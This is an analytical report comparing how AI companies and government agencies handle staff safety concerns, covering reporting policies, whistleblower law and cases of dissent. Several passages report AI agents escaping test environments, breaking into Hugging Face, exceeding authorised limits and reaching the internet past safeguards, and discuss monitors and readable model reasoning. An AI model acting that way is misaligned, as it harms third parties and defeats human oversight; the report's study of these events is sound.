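When an employee raises a safety concern, OpenAI conducts a review that it says is "not considered a formal investigation". The compliance team asks relevant experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, the team can close the matter. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leaders, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The employee can't insist on any of these referrals. OpenAI promises to tell her when the review ends, but it sets no deadline and doesn't promise to explain its reasons if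 it rejects her argument.

When a researcher at OpenAI reports a skipped test, the compliance team must decide which process applies. OpenAI lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the policy on dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern. To get an investigation, the researcher may have to show that somebody skipped the test on purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the April 2025 edition of the framework, in which OpenAI promised to investigate reported breaches.

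Staff can use OpenAI's safety process to raise arguments about danger even when nobody has broken a rule. The process might also cover the researcher's argument about rivals, since OpenAI defines a safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. But she should expect little to come of raising it. OpenAI tells staff that when leaders have made a decision with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is reasonable advice, but the people who made a decision will usually think they met those conditions.

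Like the State Department's Dissent Channel, the safety process is a reporting mechanism. Its main advantage over the channel is that the compliance team doesn't make release decisions, so the team has less reason to defend them than the Policy Planning Staff has to defend the Secretary. But the process relies on experts, who may have worked on the decision themselves if few people at the company understand the risk. OpenAI promises a check for conflicts of interest only in misconduct cases.

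### What Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, 8 July edition), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, or to an executive who doesn't work under that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breaches it confirms and protect the reporter from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, which meets part of the letter's first request.

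This route is narrow. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, notes that Anthropic's detailed rules for these reports are explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Other policies cover other misconduct and breaches of the law, but they were not public when AIWI wrote. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two further channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

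Most of Anthropic's current reporting rules date from its February 2026 rewrite of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the May 2025 edition, staff sent anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who updated the board on substantial cases and overall trends. The February edition added a second recipient and gave the board quarterly updates on every report, including those investigators had not confirmed. These changes make it harder for one executive to suppress a complaint. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. In March, Anthropic (2026) also published updated reporting rules that let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach.

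But Anthropic dropped two promises that would have been useful to dissenters. In 2025 it said it would create pathways for staff to raise any issue related to the policy, including "the overall risk levels of our models", and would periodically publish information about internal reports of noncompliance. The current policy says only that Anthropic may give public notice of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The general forum may partly replace the lost pathways, but Anthropic has published no assurance that anyone will answer what staff post there.

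The rewrite also changed what counts as a breach. The 2025 edition committed Anthropic to restricting a model's release and further training if it couldn't show that the required safeguards were in place. An employee who thought leaders had ignored this rule could report noncompliance. Under the current edition, Anthropic commits to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead over competitors. In most other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the benefits justify the risks, and Anthropic publishes the reasoning. A bad decision doesn't breach the policy if they followed this procedure, so employees can probably challenge fewer decisions than before, even though the reporting process is stronger.

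An Anthropic employee who disagrees with a lawful decision now has her best chance to object when the company drafts a Risk Report, its assessment of its models' dangers, every three to six months. Anthropic asks staff to comment on weaknesses in the draft. It sends their comments with the report to the two executives who approve it, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the trust must themselves approve a report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on comparisons with the risks from other companies' models. That could be a good time for the employee to make her argument about rivals.

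Anthropic's leaders receive staff objections before they approve the document being criticised, which is an advantage over the Dissent Channel. However, the company doesn't promise to answer individual comments, and it can release a model between reports. Since July, it also only has to show the complete report to 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance, although the rest still get a lightly redacted version. As the company grows, more of its staff will have to comment without seeing the most sensitive evidence.

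### Google DeepMind, Meta and a comparison

Google and Meta staff can report breaches of the law or company policy under their employers' general codes of conduct, which ban retaliation. Neither company is known to have published a route specifically for AI safety concerns. Both are publicly traded, so federal law requires their audit committees to accept anonymous employee complaints about accounting. A Google engineer who thinks the company misreported its revenue therefore has a clearer published route to the board than one who thinks a model is dangerous.

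| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and other workers | Staff; outside evaluators seem to qualify too | Staff, under general codes of conduct |
| Subject | Misconduct, or any good-faith AI safety concern | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of the law or company policy |
| Recipient | Compliance team or anonymous Integrity Line; other offices for misconduct | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Managers, human resources or compliance staff |
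| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Guaranteed by law for accounting complaints |
| Deadlines | For misconduct only: 2 business days to acknowledge, 30 days to update | Prompt investigation, with no number of days | None known for AI safety |
| Reply | Notice that a review has ended | None promised in the scaling policy | None known for AI safety |
| Access to the board | If the compliance team escalates the concern | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice of serious confirmed breaches | Audit committee, for accounting |
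| Ban on reprisal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publication | Policy public; no commitment to publish reports | Policy public; may announce serious confirmed breaches | General codes public |

AI companies have only recently begun publishing AI-specific whistleblowing policies. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, OpenAI linked to a public policy, while Anthropic and xAI said theirs were private (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Anthropic published its rules on noncompliance reports soon afterwards, and OpenAI revised its policy in January. Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that this could pressure other companies to follow.

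### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more in some respects than these documents promise. It applies to companies that train the largest models, with the strictest duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These companies must give certain employees an anonymous way to report internally and send the reporter monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This gives employees a firmer right to information than OpenAI's safety process does, but a company can comply without answering the employee's argument.

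The law covers reports that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The researcher's fear of mass deaths could qualify even if the release were lawful, but her argument about rivals almost certainly would not.

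Her report about the skipped test might qualify too, because SB 53 makes large companies publish a safety framework and follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. It would also matter which document required the test, because Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in a framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of that policy is not automatically a breach of state law.

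California's SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but an engineer who trains the model and notices the same problem might not, and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but not one who reports only a danger. Neither law protects employees who take their concerns to a newspaper.

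Employees covered by SB 53 can also report directly to the state attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way even if she had not reported. From 2027 the attorney general must publish yearly anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, which could give outsiders their first regular figures on how often AI company staff use an official route.

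A company's own ban on retaliation is weaker than a legal one. AIWI warns that internal policies usually don't create rights an American employee can enforce in court. It also cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure doesn't show this, because most whistleblowers probably tell their employer first. If 95% of whistleblowers reported internally, they could make up 90% of the cases and still be safer than those who went straight to a regulator.

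Other governments add less for someone who simply disagrees:

- European Union: Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. Firms with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects former staff and contractors, and in limited circumstances people who go to the press. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code for powerful AI models agree to promote a healthy risk culture, and the code gives letting staff challenge decisions about serious risks as one example. This is the closest any of these rules comes to covering disagreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.
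- New York: The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It focuses on companies' safety plans and incident reports and doesn't seem to create a channel for staff, who can still use the state's general whistleblower law.
- Illinois: According to a September 2026 paper on outside evaluators, SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. An auditor might find the skipped test without anyone having to report it.

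The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers across the industry who report violations of federal law or serious dangers from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law by October 2026. It would not protect someone who objects to a lawful release without alleging such a danger.

### How outsiders score the companies

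Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes risk culture, board oversight and audits, was 20%. Most companies could do much better by copying their peers, since one that matched the best existing governance practice on each criterion would have scored 75%.

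Low governance scores suggest that a dissenter may have nobody independent to hear her concerns. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

The researchers assessed written commitments, not conduct, so these scores don't measure how safe staff feel about speaking up. They looked at safety frameworks, so they could have missed a good reporting policy that a company kept in a separate document. Their work also predates Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's January policy.

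The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) noted that OpenAI's public policy described how the company would investigate reports and protect the people who made them, and that Anthropic had given further details of its policy in the survey. But a published policy is useful only if staff know about it and believe it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies.

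### Proposals that would give dissenters a ruling

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considered what would happen if the US government took direct control of building AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Drawing on expert interviews, she proposed a dissent channel to resolve disagreements raised by technical staff. A surrogate could present a dissenter's case to keep the dissenter anonymous. She also suggested extending federal whistleblower law to cover use of the channel.

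As with disputes about reactors, a panel could probably settle whether the company skipped a test or whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, but it would struggle to resolve the argument about rivals. The surrogate is a good idea, but on a team of five, colleagues may recognise the dissenter from her argument.

Speed would also be a problem, because an AI company can train and release a model in less time than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used to allow for a ruling. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause, which might help a dissenter more than a ruling that comes after the release. She also proposes an urgent messaging system modelled on one that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, the agencies' system cut the time it took to get critical intelligence to the White House from nine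 and a half hours to less than one.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access much like an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A senior safety employee would be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if the company still failed to act. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to hosting such evaluators.

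This escalation route is for evaluators, but staff could benefit from it too. The evaluators would interview employees and read internal documents, so the researcher could point them to the skipped test. If they confirmed that it was skipped, they could publish the finding under their own names. The company could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing.

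Whether an employee would dare to talk to outside evaluators depends on the terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators as one way to protect trade secrets. If that meant a company minder sat in on interviews, an employee who feared reprisal would probably say very little. Companies could solve this by letting evaluators hold private interviews and keep their sources confidential, while still controlling which documents leave the company.

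## What happened when AI company staff raised concerns, compared with governments

In the publicly known cases, AI company staff rarely changed a decision by warning their leaders in private. Leaders changed their decisions more often when many employees objected together, or when a test or an accident exposed the danger. Most of these cases come from OpenAI, which reporters have followed more closely than its rivals, so they may not be typical of the industry.

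### Complaints to OpenAI's board in 2023

In the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever confirmed in a 2025 deposition that the memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it.

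No dissent message could have had this result, because the Policy Planning Staff can't remove a Secretary of State. But Altman's removal lasted only five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. Altman returned and most of the directors left. The threat to leave gave staff a lot of power, but they used it to protect Altman, whom their senior colleagues had complained about.

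People disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's dismissal. OpenAI said in March 2024 that a law firm's review had traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Reuters reported at the time that researchers had warned the board about a breakthrough, but a source told The Verge that the board never received such a warning. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, later cited the Reuters report in a letter to Altman.

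### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher, wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He says he showed it to colleagues and some leaders, then sent it to board members after a serious security incident. According to him, managers were unhappy about this and gave him a formal warning.

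OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says OpenAI told him it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI has said his concerns did not lead to his departure, and it disputes his description of its security.

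Both accounts could be partly true, if Aschenbrenner broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. No independent party has ruled on his case, whereas Arthur Purcell, the labour officer in Melbourne, could take a similar dispute to a grievance board.

### Google staff and Project Maven

In 2018 Google employees protested openly against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. More than 3,000 signed a letter to the chief executive that April, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

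This is a clearer success than any large case in the Dissent Channel's archive. It also fits the theory that leaders give way when they need the objectors more than the policy. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, while the company had more than $100 billion in yearly revenue and was competing hard for AI engineers.

But the protest changed only Google's part in the project. Other contractors, reportedly including Palantir, took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter, urging their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused. Employees who persuade their own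 company to refuse work may achieve little if a rival will do it.

### Warnings before the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to messages seen by The New York Times, whose report DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

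OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. It isn't clear whether the two employees used those channels. They may have written directly to executives, in which case their experience is weak evidence of how the compliance team would have handled the concern. A lack of channels doesn't explain what happened, though, because OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and a board safety committee in June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

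The employees were right about the weakness, and there is some evidence that fixing it would have helped. In late October, OpenAI said its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the Hugging Face incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A replay is an easier test than a live incident because the engineers knew what had gone wrong before they built the monitors. Still, a warning that early would have given someone time to stop the agents.

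Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI also failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. OpenAI could have acted on these signs even if no employee had dissented. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes by their own models, but no similar account of ignored staff warnings seems to have emerged from those companies.

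### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had argued internally for keeping AI models' written reasoning visible to people, which makes it easier to notice a model planning something harmful.

Balesni and Korbak had first raised concerns inside OpenAI. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni helped write a proposal that companies should not build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets first. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that the company had asked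 to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He had complained internally that METR might not get enough access.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company dismissed them. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking to the site.

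OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach beyond anything the researchers had described, but did not say what it was.

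The researchers say they never received a written explanation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He objects: "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year before, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal unclear.

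Outsiders can't tell who is right. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but happy that he was allowed to say so. That supports the company's claim that it tolerated criticism. But the company has asked everyone to accept a serious accusation without details, and it removed three leading advocates of outside scrutiny on the same day.

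On 8 October the three published a letter to the board and OpenAI's safety committees. They urged the company to honor its promise to host outside safety auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and set clear rules for how staff may talk to outside safety groups. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with their recommendations. OpenAI has since announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, but the letter probably had little influence on this, because the company had already promised it in September, before the dismissals.

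Korbak says former colleagues tell him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable whichever side is right, because nobody outside the company knows which conversation it found unacceptable.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, including whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. As members of the minority party, they could not force him to answer. The diplomats in Dublin, by contrast, had an inspector general who could examine both sides' evidence.

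### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter added

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon become automated and advance faster than people's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down now.

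More than 1,100 people signed on the first day, and the number passed 1,200 the next. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted a rough count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 4% |

A similar share of the State Department's staff signed the 2017 travel-ban message, and the White House publicly rebuked the signers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' letter within about a day. The diplomats had asked a president to reverse his own decision, whereas the AI employees had asked a third party for something their leaders already wanted, or could at least support without giving up much.

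It is therefore doubtful that the letter was dissent. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers in a launch-day copy of the list were anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Some may have feared their employers, though others may just have wanted to avoid attention online.

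An employee who tells her managers that the industry is moving too fast can expect them to answer that slowing down alone would only help their rivals. They may be right, and no compliance team can solve that problem. The letter did what no company's internal route could, by letting employees of competing companies show one another and the government that they shared the worry. John Schulman, a signer and the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing.

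The request had to be mild to win such wide agreement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes one Google signer who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but still preferred a plan to a panicked response. Nate Soares, who leads an institute that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the wording played down the danger.

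Its effect on policy is hard to find. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called for coordinated pacing in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), but they cited AI models going rogue as the reason. Later that month President Trump and AI company leaders agreed to a voluntary 308-word safety pact. The administration had given no details of how to carry it out, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Neither step created the international tools that the signers had requested.

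A public resignation may have done as much to draw attention. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning that spread widely online, and Amodei and Altman both called for pacing development soon afterwards. But Amodei had already signed the July letter and Altman had spoken of the need for pacing, so Coxon probably affected the timing of their calls more than their opinions.

### When a test result stops a release

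In late September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The New York Times attributed the decision to security concerns raised by the company's researchers. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reporting such a result is part of a researcher's job rather than an act of dissent. Researchers don't need to go around their managers to do it, and leaders can act on the finding without admitting that an earlier decision was wrong.

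OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models that month was similar. The company had discovered that a model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review then found other cases that nobody had noticed.

The distinction isn't perfect, because someone has to decide what to test and argue that a bad result matters. Earlier objections may also have made leaders quicker to react. The two employees who had complained about monitoring might have had more success if they could have shown executives an agent escaping, but their complaint was that OpenAI wasn't watching closely enough to catch an escape. A company that acts only on test results will tend to miss objections to the tests, so it most needs a channel for those.

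OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November (thezvi, *AI #196*). A bad test can delay a product without changing the company's broader plans.

### What hotline data from other companies show

The best field data on company channels come from ordinary businesses. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports that staff at more than 900 listed American companies made between 2004 and 2017, using records from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems. Companies whose staff reported more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. In early results the researchers described in 2018, a company with one standard deviation more reporting had about 7% fewer lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

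So heavy use of a hotline is probably a good sign, and light use may mean that staff don't trust it. But the study doesn't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Companies where people feel safe to report may have better managers. All the companies had also chosen to buy the same provider's system.

The larger problem is that most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment, theft or unfair treatment, where an investigator can find out what happened and the company usually wants it to stop. The hotline evidence therefore supports the routes AI companies offer for reporting misconduct, but it has almost no bearing on an employee who thinks a lawful release is reckless. A company could also go years without a lawsuit before one of its models caused a disaster.

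### Which government findings carry over

| | State Department | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rules | Nobody has to | A senior manager, on issues that get past an initial rating | Investigators, on rule-breaking; nobody has to on a lawful decision |
| Timetable | Reply normally due in 30–60 working days | Target of 11–21 business days since March 2026 | No deadline for a decision on a safety concern |
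| Appeal | None | None since 2025 | None published |
| Record | Message and reply, usually secret for decades | Written ruling, which the agency may publish | Company files, which outsiders have no general right to see |
| Outside audience | Congress, after a struggle; the press, after a leak | Congress and the public | Regulators, for serious dangers; otherwise mostly the press |

The main finding about the Dissent Channel seems to apply to the AI companies too. When nobody has to rule on an objection, leaders can set it aside if it conflicts with something they want more. Leaders did this in 1971 to protect Nixon's opening to China and in early 2026 to keep to a release date.

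The NRC's experience is more encouraging for technical questions, such as whether a company monitors its models well enough. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". A reply within 60 working days could arrive after the next model, but a ruling within 11 to 21 working days might come in time.

OpenAI may have one advantage over both agencies. Its 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, calls this the most important concession the two states won. No such rule stops a Secretary of State from weighing the president's political interests. But the rule helps an employee only if the compliance team sends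 her concern to the directors.

The findings on reprisal apply less well to AI companies. A manager at the State Department can quietly damage a diplomat's chances of promotion, but dismissing her openly is harder. An American company can usually dismiss an employee at once without proving a reason. The employee may suffer less in the long run, because AI researchers can find another well-paid job more easily than diplomats can find similar work. In theory, this should also give researchers more influence while they stay. The threat of leaving is weaker if a researcher has few allies or if leaders see her as an obstacle.

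The archive's success rate doesn't apply to AI companies. It is based on about 20 foreign policy disputes, and AI companies have no equivalent of the 25-year rule that made the older messages public. An employee whose concern led to a safer release may never be able to tell anyone. If executives ignored her, the public may find out only if somebody leaks the emails.

Waiting for new leaders is also a worse strategy at a company. Thomas Boyatt's career recovered once Kissinger left the State Department, and every Secretary leaves eventually. A chief executive has no fixed term, and Altman got his job back after the board dismissed him.
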